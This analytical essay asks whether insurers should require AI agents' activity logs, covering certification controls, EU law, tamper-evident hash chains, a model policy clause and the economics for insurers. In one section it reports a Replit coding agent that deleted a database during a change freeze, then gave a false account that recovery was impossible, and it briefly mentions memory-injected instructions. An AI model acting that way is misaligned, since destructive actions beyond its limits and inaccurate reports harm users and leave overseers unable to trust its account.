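Cyber insurers have the most experience with computer logs. *Cyber resilience* (2022), a guide by the broker Marsh McLennan, lists logging and monitoring tenth among twelve controls that companies should have. It recommends keeping logs accessible for at least three months and backed up for at least a year.

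The guide mainly treats logs as a way to stop an attack, because security staff who watch them may notice an intruder and respond before the damage spreads. It mentions their value as evidence in its advice on software that monitors laptops and servers. That software's logs can show when an attack began, how far it went and what caused it.

Marsh McLennan Agency's *Quick hit list of 12 security controls for the insured* also tells customers to enable logging for all systems, software and devices at the edge of the network. *Why cyber insurance is a business-critical asset*, from the British accountants' association ICAEW, includes logging among twelve controls that make a company insurable, or at least ready to deal with a claim.

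There is some evidence that the monitoring works. A Marsh McLennan study ranked logging and monitoring among the five most effective of the twelve categories, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Groundbreaking research from Marsh McLennan reveals direct link between key cybersecurity controls*. But that ranking was based on running a security operations centre or paying an outside firm to run one, so a company that stored a year of logs without reviewing them should not expect the same benefit.

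It is less clear how firmly insurers insist on logging. The research announcement describes all twelve categories as "commonly required by cyber insurers", but the 2022 guide says only that insurers have made "certain controls" a minimum requirement. The guide mentions insurers' demands when discussing multi-factor authentication and email filtering, but not when discussing logging. Both are brokers' documents, not insurance policies. They support the view that underwriters ask about logging and may turn away applicants without it, but they don't establish a duty like the one in the iron-safe clause, under which a merchant could lose a claim by failing to produce the books.

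This difference could decide whether the insurer pays a claim. Suppose a company truthfully tells its insurer in January that it keeps logs for a year, then cuts this to two weeks in March to save on storage. An attacker gets in that summer, and the relevant logs are gone before anyone notices. If the insurer had only asked about logs on the application form, the company's answer was true when given, so the insurer would probably have to pay unless the policy also required the company to report such changes. If keeping a year of logs was a condition of the policy, the insurer could refuse or reduce the payment, subject to the kind of reasonable reading that helped the hardware shop.

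An insurer can also ask for a record after a loss. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major AI claim. Investigators would struggle to write a reliable report without the agent's logs.

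## What logging do AI insurers ask for, and what would a condition say?

AIUC requires logs from every company whose AI agents it certifies, under control E015 of its AIUC-1 standard. The logs should support incident investigation, auditing and explanations of how the system behaved, according to *Log model activity*, a third-party copy of an early version of the control on myctrl.tools. A claims adjuster needs logs for much the same reasons, but a company could meet the control and still lack the records needed to decide a claim.

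### What AIUC's control requires

In that version, the company has to record the agent's inputs, processing steps and outputs, and store these logs with access controls and "appropriate" retention periods. Protection against tampering is only supplemental, which seems to mean a company can pass without it. There is no minimum retention period, so a company could delete its logs after 30 days and argue that this was appropriate.

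The company renews its evidence every 12 months, and a typical piece of evidence is a screenshot of the logging settings. A screenshot from January can't show that the agent was still logging in June. AIUC's technical tests wouldn't necessarily reveal that logging had stopped. *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) lists hallucinations, prompt injections, data leakage, unsafe tool calls and harmful outputs among the risks they cover, and an agent could do well on all of these with its logging switched off. Sigman works for Schellman, which audits companies against the standard.

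AIUC appears to have since made the control stricter. AERF (2026), a project that designs signed records of agents' actions, paraphrases a later version that also covers the parameters and results of tool calls, tasks that one agent passes to another, and decisions to grant or refuse permission. AERF also describes a separate control, D003.3, for the name, version and inputs of each tool an agent uses. Its paraphrase may not be fully reliable, because AERF wants AIUC to recommend its format and misstates what AIUC's initials stand for.

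But AIUC mentions D003.3 in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, its response to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system. The response describes human approval of sensitive actions as a supplemental control, so a certified refund agent might have no approvals to log.

HITRUST, which certifies companies' information security, has drafted a more precise requirement. Logs would have to record the exact input and output, the time, the user account, the origin of the request and the version of the model. Each organisation would still set its own rules for how long to keep the logs.

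### From a question to a condition

Insurers can ask for logs in several ways, and the customer has much more to lose under some of them.

| Demand | What the business must do | What poor logging can cost it |
|---|---|---|
| Question on an application form | Describe its logging truthfully | A higher price or a refusal; a false answer can cost it the whole policy |
| Discount | Log more than other customers | The discount |
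| Certification requirement | Meet E015 or a similar control | The certificate, and any insurance that depends on it |
| Duty to cooperate after a claim | Hand over the records it has | Some or all of the claim, if it withholds them |
| Condition of cover | Keep specified logs throughout the policy | Some or all of the claim, even if it answered every question honestly |

E015 is a certification requirement, so a company that fails it may not get AIUC's certificate. An insured company's policy, not E015, determines whether the company would lose a claim because its logging stopped.

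EPC Group, a technology vendor, claims that Munich Re, Armilla, Testudo and other providers of explicit AI cover require documented evidence of governance before they underwrite. Even if this is true, that evidence could be a written policy instead of a working log. Trout and colleagues want industry bodies to write standard application forms for AI, so what applicants must disclose about their logs probably still varies between insurers. They also recommend that insurers demand a forensic report before settling a major claim, which would be closer to a condition, but they don't describe this as current practice.

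None of these documents makes cover depend on keeping an activity log. The clearest examples of conditions that make cover depend on record-keeping are still the old iron-safe clause and the records conditions in jewellers' policies.

A policy that doesn't require logs can still make them necessary, because the policyholder normally has to prove that its loss is covered. Cowbell's new policy, for example, will pay when an agent exceeds its authority or acts without a required approval. A business that can't show what authority its agent had, or whether anyone approved the action, may be unable to prove its claim. The duty to cooperate usually covers only existing records, so it won't help an insurer if the business kept none.

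### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires some businesses to keep logs whether or not they buy insurance. Under Article 12, high-risk AI systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an explainer from a German engineering association, one purpose is to capture events that could indicate emerging risks or significant modifications. The logs should also help the supplier and the deployer monitor the system in use.

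Article 19 requires the supplier to keep the logs it controls for a period suited to the system's purpose, and at least six months. Article 26 gives deployers the same duty. Other laws, particularly those on data protection, can change the period.

These duties have not started. The EU postponed them from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for systems used in sensitive fields such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, as National Law Review reported in July 2026.

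An agent that rejects job applicants would count as high-risk, but a retailer's refund agent normally would not. Even for the hiring agent, the Act mostly describes the purposes logs should serve rather than what each record must contain. Standards bodies have been working on that detail. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* describes a draft European standard with requirements and guidance for AI logging, and ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* describes an international one with a model for the information logs should hold.

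An insurer that required only that its customers comply with the Act would therefore get no logs from most refund agents. It might get six months of records from a hiring agent, but those could be deleted before a rejected applicant sued.

### Why an agent's own account is not enough

In July 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted a database during a freeze on changes while building an application for Jason Lemkin, a software investor. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. When Lemkin asked whether he could restore the data, the agent told him he couldn't, but he tried anyway and succeeded.

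An adjuster who relied on the agent's account would have treated the database as permanently lost, and the insurer might have paid to rebuild data that Lemkin could recover for free. The agent's fabricated records could have caused the opposite mistake by making a damaged database look complete.

The agent also told Lemkin that it had "panicked", which is poor evidence of why it deleted anything. A language model asked to explain its behaviour will usually produce something plausible, whether or not it matches the actual cause. In its response to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC recommends treating models' summaries of their reasoning as "unverified explanations", and cites the Board's observation that the reasoning a model displays may not reflect the steps it took. According to AERF, the later version of E015 still calls for reasoning traces where they are available. These traces may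 give an investigator useful leads, as long as they aren't treated as proof of why the agent acted.

An insurer could have answered most of the questions from records kept by systems outside the agent. A database can keep its own log of the deletion command, the account that sent it and the time. The backup system would show whether a good copy existed. Replit's permissions would show why an agent under a freeze could still delete data, which may matter more to an insurer than the agent's reasons.

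### What a usable log contains

For a retailer's refund agent, a trace that an adjuster could use would contain roughly the following.

| Record | What the adjuster can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs, including the retailer's standing instructions and any documents the agent retrieved | What information the agent had and what it told the customer |
| Tool calls, with their parameters and results | Whether the agent sent the refund, for how much and to whom |
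| The agent's identity and permissions | Whether it had authority to send that amount |
| Approvals, refusals and overrides | Who approved the refund, what they saw and how long they took |
| Versions of the model, instructions and tools | What had changed since the insurer tested the agent |

This is close to the list that AIUC gave the Financial Stability Board, and much more than the early version of E015 required. AIUC would also keep the outcomes of automatic policy checks, so the log would include blocked refunds. A hundred blocked attempts to refund $5,000 would be a useful warning, even though nobody lost money.

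A gateway between the agent and the payment system can keep the log out of the agent's reach by writing the record before it passes the request on. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a standard format that uses this approach for higher-trust deployments. In simpler deployments, the agent may write its own records.

Sharif's format also marks whether the system wrote each record before or after the action. Suppose the retailer requires a person to approve refunds above $1,000. If the system wrote the record after the refund, somebody might have added the approval once the money had gone, so a record written beforehand is better evidence that the approval came first. For high-risk systems, Sharif would require a record before every payment and every change to an outside system, and another afterwards with the result.

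Even if an agent can't alter its log, the company that runs the agent might. *SCITT AI Agent Execution* (Emirdag, 2026) points out that a business can alter logs it controls and may have a reason to do so when an insurer asks for them. Another proposal, the IETF's *AGTP-LOG* (2026), has the platform that operates the log sign each entry, so the agent can't forge one.

### How a hash chain reveals changes

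Sharif uses a hash chain to make changes detectable. A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a piece of data, and changing a single character produces a completely different one. Each record contains the hash of the record before it:

previous hash in record N = hash of record N − 1

If somebody changes record 40, its hash no longer matches the one stored in record 41. But a person who controls the whole log could rewrite record 41 to match, and then every record after it. Tampering is much easier to detect if an outsider holds a copy of the latest hash. A retailer could send its insurer one 64-character hash every night. The insurer would learn nothing about the retailer's customers from the hash, but could later tell whether anyone had changed the records it covers.

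A hash chain also can't detect an action that nobody recorded, because it links only recorded actions. To find missing actions, the retailer has to compare the log with an independent source. If its payment processor shows 200,000 refunds and its log shows 190,000, the log is missing at least 10,000.

A more serious limitation for insurers is that Sharif's format, to protect privacy, lets the log store only hashes of prompts and outputs. An adjuster could use a hash to check that a transcript was genuine, but not to recover the text of a deleted one. The retailer would need a second, secure store for the full text, which Sharif allows but does not require.

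When privacy law requires a company to erase a record, the format leaves a marker with the date, the stated reason and the original hash. This is a sensible compromise, but a company could also erase an embarrassing record and cite privacy. The adjuster would know that a record was missing but couldn't tell what it had said.

The format is an Internet-Draft, a working document that individuals can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, so an insurer shouldn't treat it as an official standard. The first version, from March 2026, had no formal place in the Task Force's publication process, and the August revision expires in February 2027. The revision gives the AI Act's old start date and attributes the six-month minimum to Article 12 instead of Articles 19 and 26. The technical ideas are still useful, but an insurer would have to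 check the legal claims itself.

Sharif recommends keeping logs for 12 months for high-risk systems and six months for others. Both periods are fairly short for liability insurance. If an agent gives a customer bad advice in January 2027 and the customer sues in March 2028, a system that keeps logs for 12 months will have deleted the record of that advice two months earlier. Keeping logs longer costs more and means holding personal data for longer, so 24 months might be a reasonable starting point, with records that relate to a known dispute kept beyond that.

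### A false answer about a freezer

An example claim shows how each part of the trace is useful. Suppose a wholesaler's AI customer-service agent wrongly tells a restaurant chain that the warranty on a commercial freezer covers spoiled food. The freezer breaks, the chain loses $180,000 of stock, and it sues the wholesaler. The wholesaler's policy covers false answers by its agent, except those caused by a defect in the foundation model.

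The adjuster asks the agent why it gave the answer, and it replies that it misread the warranty. If that were true, the exclusion might well apply, but based on the trace, the agent's explanation appears to be wrong.

The wholesaler had instructed the agent to answer only from company documents. When the customer asked about spoiled food, the agent retrieved the 2024 warranty, which covered it, and the model summarised that warranty correctly. The current warranty does not cover spoiled food, but nobody at the wholesaler had added it to the collection.

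The adjuster can check this by rerunning the recorded request on the same version of the model, 200 times with the 2024 warranty and 200 times with the current one. Suppose the agent gives the false answer 192 times with the 2024 warranty and never with the current one. By the rule of three, its error rate with the current warranty is probably below about 1.5%. The missing document is by far the most likely cause, so the exclusion doesn't apply and the insurer pays.

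The result could be different if the trace showed that the agent had retrieved the current warranty and contradicted it. The adjuster would then suspect the model and check whether the wholesaler's instructions had pushed it towards pleasing answers. If the agent kept giving the false answer under neutral instructions, the insurer would have a much better case for the exclusion.

If the log contains the customer's question and the agent's answer but not the document the agent retrieved, the adjuster can't tell the two versions of the story apart, because the question and answer are the same in both. The insurer would then probably fail to prove the exclusion and have to pay. According to a draft on AI insurance submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the inability to reconstruct a decision is the main source of disputed claims and slow settlements. That is only an assertion,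 but disputes like this one would be hard to settle without a record of the retrieved document.

### A model clause

An insurer that wanted reliable traces could put something like this in its policy:

> 1. Whenever a listed agent makes a payment, sends a message outside the company or changes a business system, the policyholder will keep a trace. The trace will show the inputs, retrieved documents, outputs, tool calls and results, permissions, approvals, and versions of the model and instructions.
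> 2. The policyholder will store traces for 24 months where the agent cannot change or delete them, in a form that reveals later changes. If it learns of a possible claim, it will keep the relevant traces until the claim closes.
> 3. If a supplier holds the traces, the policyholder will secure a contractual right to obtain them.
> 4. If a trace is missing, the insurer may reduce its payment only by the part of the loss that it cannot reasonably verify without that trace. It will not reduce its payment under this clause if the policyholder shows that it took reasonable care to keep the trace.
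> 5. The insurer may refuse a claim if the policyholder deliberately destroyed or altered a trace relevant to it.

The clause covers listed agents because the insurer has to know which systems it is insuring. The insurer would need to specify separately whether the policy covers an agent that an employee set up without telling anyone. The paragraph on suppliers matters because many deployers buy finished agents and never see the full logs. After an accident, a supplier may refuse to hand over a trace if it shows the supplier's software was at fault.

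The allowance for reasonable care resembles the Supreme Court's treatment of the hardware shop whose owners lost their inventory while escaping a fire. The policyholder still has to prove its loss in the ordinary way, but it can use bank records, emails or anything else that survives.

Insurers may think this is too lenient, because a business that neglects its logs pays nothing extra unless it has a claim, and then it loses only the part of the claim that nobody can verify. An insurer could give customers a definite reason to keep traces by setting a higher deductible for claims without them. A strict condition would be a stronger incentive, but almost nobody could comply with it.

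### What if the logs are 95% complete?

Suppose the retailer's agent issues 200,000 refunds in a year and the log has traces for 190,000 of them. The retailer claims $200,000 for 500 undeserved refunds of $400 each. If the gaps are random, about 25 of the 500 will lack a trace, which puts at most about $10,000 of the claim in doubt. The payment processor's records may verify some of that amount.

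But logging software often fails all at once. If it stopped for 18 days, about 5% of the year, and a fraudster made all 500 claims during those days, the log would contain none of them. The log would be 95% complete in both cases, but in the second case the whole $200,000 would be in doubt. An insurer should therefore care mostly about which records are missing. The overall percentage is more useful as a warning. The retailer could compare its log with the payment processor's records every week and tell the insurer if the match fell below, say, 99%. AIUC similarly includes changes to logging among the events that should trigger a new assessment of an agent.

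A strict clause might instead say that the insurer owes nothing unless the policyholder has a trace of every action. If the software records each refund with 99.99% reliability and its failures are independent, the chance of a complete log after 200,000 refunds is 0.9999^200,000, or roughly one in 500 million. The insurer could then refuse almost every claim on a technicality. When the iron-safe clause raised a similar problem, American courts required only substantial compliance, but a retailer would be unwise to rely on a judge doing so again.

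### What if the gap had nothing to do with the loss?

Suppose the retailer's marketing agent stops logging on March 1 and starts again on March 20. In April the refund agent pays a fraudster, and its traces are complete. The insurer pays in full under the model clause. If the policy instead had a strict condition covering all of the retailer's agents, whether the insurer had to pay would depend on the law.

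In the United Kingdom, section 10 of the Insurance Act 2015 applies if the logging requirement is a warranty, a strict promise by the policyholder. Breaking a warranty used to end the insurer's liability from then on, even if the policyholder remedied the breach before any loss. Under section 10, the breach only suspends cover until the policyholder remedies it. The April loss would be covered, because the retailer had fixed its logging by then.

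An exception applies to a later loss attributable to something that happened during the breach. For example, if an attacker planted instructions in the refund agent's memory on March 10 and the agent obeyed them in April, the insurer might still be able to refuse the claim.

Section 11 looks more helpful. It prevents an insurer from relying on a breach if the policyholder shows that the breach could not have increased the risk of the loss that actually occurred in the circumstances in which it occurred. A gap in the marketing agent's log could hardly have made refund fraud more likely.

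However, section 11 covers only terms that tend to reduce the risk of a particular kind of loss, or of loss at a particular place or time. A duty to have staff watch a live log probably qualifies, because they might catch a fraudster. But storing logs that nobody reads until after a loss doesn't make the loss less likely, so a duty to store them may not qualify. In that case, section 11 would not protect the retailer.

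Putting monitoring and storage into the same clause may not solve this. In *MOK Petro Energy v Argo* (2024), a High Court judge considering a cargo insurance warranty thought that section 11 concerns the effect of complying with the whole term, not the consequences of the particular lapse. The judge didn't need that point to decide the case, so later courts may disagree. If they follow it, a retailer that watched its logs carefully but failed to store them could still lose its claim, because the clause as a whole reduces the risk of fraud.

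Insurers and business customers can also agree to weaken the protection both sections give, as long as the wording is clear and the insurer draws the customer's attention to it. A British retailer should therefore ask for that protection in the policy itself, as in the fourth paragraph of the model clause.

American law varies by state, but New York has a similar gap. Under its insurance statute, a policyholder who breaks a warranty loses cover only if the breach materially increases the risk of loss. The statute defines a warranty as a term about facts that affect the risk of a loss occurring, and a duty to keep records doesn't fit that definition easily. New York courts have enforced jewellers' records conditions as conditions precedent, and they could treat an AI logging condition the same way. Many states require an insurer to show that late notice or poor cooperation harmed its handling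 of a claim. A court might extend that approach to missing logs, but the policyholder can't count on it.

### A wrong answer on the application form

An insurer may not need a logging condition if the customer gave a false answer before buying the policy. In *Travelers v. International Control Services* (2022), the insurer asked a federal court in Illinois to cancel a cyber policy after a ransomware attack. The customer, an electronics manufacturer, had stated in its application that it used multi-factor authentication for access to important systems. Travelers alleged that the company used it only for its firewall, not for the server the attackers reached.

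Illinois law lets an insurer cancel a policy over a false statement in the application if the applicant intended to deceive, or if the statement materially affected the insurer's acceptance of the risk. An honest mistake can therefore be enough. The court didn't decide whether Travelers was right, because the policyholder agreed to the cancellation within about two months. The case doesn't establish much law, but it shows that an insurer will use an applicant's description of its security to cancel a policy.

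The same could happen with logs. Suppose a retailer answers yes to "Do you log all actions by your AI agents?" but has complete traces for its refund agent and none for its purchasing agent. If the refund agent then causes a loss, an American insurer might try to cancel the whole policy, including cover for claims where the evidence is complete. That would be far harsher than the reduction in the model clause.

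An honest mistake by a business has milder consequences under British law. If the insurer would still have sold the policy but charged more, it can reduce the claim payment in proportion. A retailer that paid £30,000 for a policy that should have cost £40,000 would receive 75% of its claim. The insurer can still cancel the policy if the false answer was deliberate or reckless, or if it would not have offered cover on any terms.

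Insurers could avoid many of these disputes by asking a question with a checkable answer. On the application form, they could ask how many payments the payment processor recorded for each agent last month and how many of those have a matching trace. The retailer could then truthfully report traces for 95% of its refund agent's payments and none of its purchasing agent's, and the insurer could decide before the policy began whether to accept that, charge more or require a repair.

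## What does an insurer gain and lose by requiring logs?

An insurer has little reason to require logs unless it expects to earn more by doing so. Logs provide better evidence, which usually helps the insurer when the policy covers the customer's own losses but can increase what the insurer has to pay when the policy covers the customer's liability to other people.

### Cheaper verification

The cost of checking claims affects what an insurer can offer. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, analysed a contract in which only the policyholder knows how large a loss was until somebody pays to verify it. The policyholder would report whichever loss brought the largest payment, so the insurer can't vary its payments without verifying the losses. Townsend showed that the best such contract verifies and pays for large losses and leaves small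 ones uninsured. This is one reason policies have deductibles, since it wouldn't make sense to spend $3,000 verifying a $2,000 loss.

If logs cut the cost of checking a claim from $3,000 to $300, the insurer could offer a much lower deductible, and the policy would be worth more to the customer. Logging doesn't exactly fit Townsend's model, which assumes that verification costs nothing until there is a claim and always reveals the truth. A business has to store traces all year, and some may be incomplete. But storing a trace is far cheaper than reading it closely, so most of the cost still comes after a loss.

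Townsend also found that random checks can work better than a fixed rule about which claims to verify. Suppose a retailer adds $2,000 of invented losses to a claim. If the insurer checks one claim in ten, the retailer has a 90% chance of gaining $2,000, which is worth $1,800 on average. With a penalty above $18,000, the retailer would lose money on average by cheating. Refusing to pay any of a $30,000 claim would be enough, if the policy and the law allow it. The retailer must still keep logs for every claim because it doesn't know which one the insurer will check.

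### Better incentives for care

Arnott and Stiglitz trace moral hazard to a lack of information, because an insurer that sees only the accident can't make its payment depend on the customer's precautions. *On Moral Hazard and Insurance* (Shavell, 1979) compares insurers that observe care with insurers that don't. According to Townsend's summary, the best policy offers full cover if the insurer observes care perfectly. The insurer doesn't need a deductible to encourage precautions because it can directly reward customers who take them and penalise those who don't.

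Activity logs give an imperfect view of care, and Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, showed that even imperfect information can make both sides better off. It only has to reveal something about the customer's care that the loss itself does not. If the insurer cares only about its average profit, the best contract satisfies:

1 / U′(s) = λ + μ × (fₐ / f)

Here s is the wealth the customer has left after a given outcome, and U′(s) is how much the customer would value another dollar at that point. The probability of the outcome is f, and fₐ is how much that probability rises when the customer takes slightly more care. The other two terms are constants, and μ is positive. Care makes losses rarer, so fₐ is negative for a loss. The contract therefore leaves the customer with less money after a loss, which is another reason for deductibles.

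With a log, the insurer can judge how careful a firm is by what the log shows as well as by whether the firm had a loss. Suppose that 3% of careless firms and 1% of careful firms have a serious loss each year, and that staff usually approve large refunds within two seconds at 60% of careless firms but only 5% of careful ones. A loss alone triples the odds that a firm was careless. A loss and two-second approvals together multiply those odds by 36, if the two are independent within each group of firms. The insurer could set a $30,000 deductible for firms whose staff usually approve large refunds that quickly and a $5,000 deductible for the rest.

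Holmstrom's result doesn't show that logging is worth its cost, because information is free in his model. Staff might also learn to wait ten seconds before clicking without reading more.

Xu and colleagues would also use traces to prevent losses, by holding an action for review when the review is expected to save more in claims than it costs. If a review costs $5 and catches every error, and the agent makes one wrong payment in 1,000, payments above $5,000 are worth reviewing. In a test on 1,000 real traces from coding agents, this kind of selective review cut the average cost of the worst 5% of outcomes by 72%. The test's dollar amounts came from rules that assign a cost to each kind of action, so it is better evidence that selective review works than of how much an insurer would save.

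### Sorting customers and recovering money

A logging requirement can also help with adverse selection. In the earlier example of financial-advice agents, careful firms had an expected loss of $2,000 a year and careless ones $8,000. An insurer might charge $2,500 with logging and $8,500 without it, so logging would save a firm $6,000. A careful firm that can set up logging for $500 will do so, while a careless firm that would have to spend $7,000 rebuilding its software will pay the higher premium. The insurer can then tell the two apart by which policy they choose, before reading any logs.

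Requiring logs is a less reliable way to identify careful customers if logging is expensive for reasons unrelated to care. A small business may supervise its agent closely but use old software that can't produce a proper log. Logs would also help the insurer set a more accurate price for each customer.

After paying a claim, an insurer can usually take over the policyholder's right to recover the money from whoever caused the loss (subrogation). If a software supplier's update made an agent pay invoices twice, the trace could show which version was running and what it did. But if the supplier's contract limits its liability to $20,000, a trace proving that the supplier caused a $200,000 loss is worth at most $20,000 to the insurer.

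### The cost of keeping logs

Storage is probably a small part of the cost of logging for most text-based agents. If a business handles 200,000 refunds a year and each produces a 50-kilobyte trace, two years of traces take up about 20 gigabytes, which costs less than $10 a year to store at ordinary cloud prices. Reading them costs much more. Checking 1% of one year's traces at three minutes each takes staff 100 hours, or $5,000 at $50 an hour. The business also has to set up and repair the logging system and control who can see the traces.

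A store of customer conversations is also a target for thieves. If it has a 0.5% chance each year of leaking, and a leak would cost $400,000, it adds $2,000 a year to expected losses. The insurer that required the logs might have to pay for that leak under the insured business's cyber policy. Logs can also contain trade secrets, such as a supplier's instructions to its agent or the prices a business is willing to accept.

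Trout and colleagues argue that much AI incident data is less sensitive than data about cyberattacks, because a figure such as the rate of invented answers can't help an attacker or identify a customer. That is true of summary figures, but a full trace often contains a customer's own words. An insurer could limit the customer data it holds by collecting only summaries during the year and asking for full traces when there is a claim.

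Some of the benefit may also go to competitors. The motor insurer that Jin and Vasserman studied kept its monitoring data to itself, but a business can show its logs to any insurer. An insurer might pay $6,000 to set up a customer's logging and then save $2,500 a year on claims. If 30% of such customers leave each year, the average customer stays for about 3.3 years and the insurer saves about $8,300. If half leave each year, it saves only $5,000, less than it spent on the setup. It could make customers pay for the setup, but then more of them might buy from an insurer that doesn't require logs.

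### Logs as evidence for the claimant

Suppose a company that sells home heaters uses a chatbot to advise customers on installing them. A customer is injured and says the chatbot told her the heater didn't need a vent. The company has an excellent defence if the log shows that the chatbot warned her to fit one, but she has an excellent case if the log confirms her account.

She might have a screenshot of the conversation anyway, but the log could be much more damaging. It might show that the chatbot had given the same advice to 300 other people, and that an employee had noticed the error in March and left the chatbot running until June. Her lawyer could then argue that the company was reckless, and other injured customers could use the same evidence. The company's liability insurer would normally have to pay for all of this, up to the policy limit.

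Records of near misses are useful for prevention, but a claimant could also use them to argue that the company knew about the danger. Trout and colleagues recommend keeping these records because they help an adjuster compare what happened with what the policyholder expected.

First-party cover has no outside claimant. A payments agent's log might show that the policyholder broke a condition, saving the insurer money at the policyholder's expense. The same log could cost the insurer money if the policyholder also had liability cover and an unpaid supplier sued.

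### Why breach investigators often write no report

Cyber insurance has already had a version of this conflict. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods held 69 interviews between 2020 and 2022 with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and others who deal with cyberattacks. The lawyers who oversee breach investigations can try to keep the findings out of court through attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications made to get or give legal advice, and work-product immunity, which protects material that a party prepares because it expects a lawsuit.

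Courts have not always accepted these arguments. Alston & Bird (2021) describe a case in which a court ordered the law firm Clark Hill to hand over a forensic report on a breach, although outside lawyers had directed the consultant. The court found that the investigation would have happened in the ordinary course of business, and that Clark Hill had wanted cybersecurity expertise rather than legal advice. Baker Donelson's *Privilege Under Fire* warns that an unprotected report can become "a roadmap for plaintiffs". Greenberg Traurig's *Privilege Under Pressure* notes that California's privacy law lets plaintiffs claim $100 to $750 for each person affected, so a breach involving 50,000 Californians could lead to a claim of $5 million to $37.5 million.

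Many lawyers have therefore stopped asking for reports. None of the 23 lawyers whom Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed always encouraged a final written report, and about half normally told investigators not to write one. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases. When investigators did write a report, lawyers often edited the wording, and one lawyer asked for "no adjectives, no adverbs".

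Insurers almost never received written findings, even though they often paid for the investigation. They usually had to rely on phone calls, which one insurer compared to "a game of telephone". A broker described lawyers who showed insurers slides but wouldn't let them keep copies or take photographs. Some lawyers admitted they worried the insurer might use the findings to refuse the claim or raise the premium.

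Insurers mostly accepted this because they would also have to pay if the report helped somebody sue their customer. Several interviewees added that an insurer that demanded reports could lose business. But one foreign insurer refused to pay a claim until it received the report, and a lawyer said that insurers asked for reports on claims in the millions of dollars but not on smaller ones. Underwriters were more interested in the reports than claims staff were, which suggests that the reports were mainly useful for learning about future risks.

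Interviews can't establish how common these practices are across the industry, but the pattern is consistent, and insurers had little reason to exaggerate their own ignorance. The study is about written reports, though, and lawyers can choose not to have a report written after an accident, whereas logs required by a policy would already exist by then. An agent's routine log is neither legal advice nor prepared for a lawsuit, so it would be very hard to keep from an American claimant who asked for relevant records.

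Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers demand reports before settling major AI claims, but this might also weaken the reports' legal protection. If every such claim required a report, a claimant could argue, as in the Clark Hill case, that the company would have produced it even without the prospect of a lawsuit.

### What happens in court if there is no log?

The extra cost of a log to a liability insurer depends on what a court would do without one. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) changes what a court would do in cases about defective products, including software, that companies place on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed the date from December 9.

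Under the directive, a claimant who has shown that a claim is plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it has. The disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. If the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the defendant can try to rebut that presumption. If the harm is of a kind that the defect typically causes, the court must also presume that the defect caused it.

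A company that never kept a log has nothing to disclose, so it may avoid this presumption. But the court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant has shown that it is likely but proving it would be excessively difficult, for example because of technical complexity. A company without a log may find that presumption hard to rebut. Breaking a mandatory safety rule can also lead to a presumption of defect if the rule was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. The AI Act's logging duties might count as such a rule, but this is untested.

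Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the loss of private data. It would not help a company that lost money because an agent paid the wrong invoice. It applies mainly to manufacturers and importers, but a company that develops a product for its own use counts as a manufacturer, so the heater company might be liable if it built its own chatbot. Two years of logs could easily be too few, because claimants have three years to sue after they learn of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, and generally lose the right after ten years.

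The rules can also help an insurer recover money. If a home insurer pays for fire damage caused by a faulty heating agent, it can take over the homeowner's claim against the manufacturer and ask for the agent's logs.

American federal courts are more lenient towards a company that has no logs. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a court can act if a party that expected a lawsuit failed to take reasonable steps to keep electronic records it should have kept, and the lost information cannot be replaced. The court can order measures to make up for the harm to the other side. It can presume the records were unfavourable, or decide the case against the party, only if the party intended to deprive its opponent of them. State courts have their own rules.

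A heater company that automatically deletes its chatbot's logs after 30 days will usually face no penalty in federal court if it had no reason to expect a lawsuit by then. Even if it had promised its insurer to keep them for two years, it would not necessarily owe an injured customer the same duty. A liability insurer could well do better in an American court if the log had never existed, but this is much less likely in Europe when somebody has been injured.

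### When is the requirement profitable?

A logging requirement is profitable for an insurer if:

V + R + S + P > L + C + B

On the left, V is the saving from cheaper investigations and fewer invalid payments, R is the money recovered from third parties, S is the saving from attracting safer customers, and P is the saving from preventing losses. On the right, L is the increase in liability payments, C is the cost of compliance, and B is the profit lost when customers leave. The customer pays C at first, but the insurer may have to cut the premium by about as much to keep the customer.

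The figures below are hypothetical yearly amounts per policy. For the payments agent, the policy is first-party cover for losses to the company that uses it. The chatbot belongs to the heater company.

| | Payments agent | Customer-service chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| V: verification | $3,600 | $2,500 |
| R: recovery | $1,200 | $400 |
| S: selection | $1,200 | $1,000 |
| P: prevention | $2,400 | $1,000 |
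| **Total gains** | **$8,400** | **$4,900** |
| L: added liability payments | $0 | $3,500 |
| C: compliance | $4,000 | $3,000 |
| B: lost business | $600 | $600 |
| **Total costs** | **$4,600** | **$7,100** |
| **Net result** | **+$3,800** | **−$2,200** |

The payments policy averages 0.2 claims a year at $120,000 each, for an expected loss of $24,000. Logs cut the cost of investigating each claim from $20,000 to $8,000, which saves $2,400 a year, and rejecting invalid parts of claims saves another $1,200. Recovery and selection each save 5% of the expected loss ($1,200), and prevention saves 10% ($2,400). One customer in ten leaves because of the requirement, taking $6,000 of profit.

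The chatbot policy averages 0.5 claims a year, 30% of them unfounded. Without logs, the insurer pays an average of $50,000 on a genuine claim and $15,000 to settle an unfounded one. Logs add $10,000 to the cost of each genuine claim, but save $10,000 on each unfounded one and $2,000 on every investigation.

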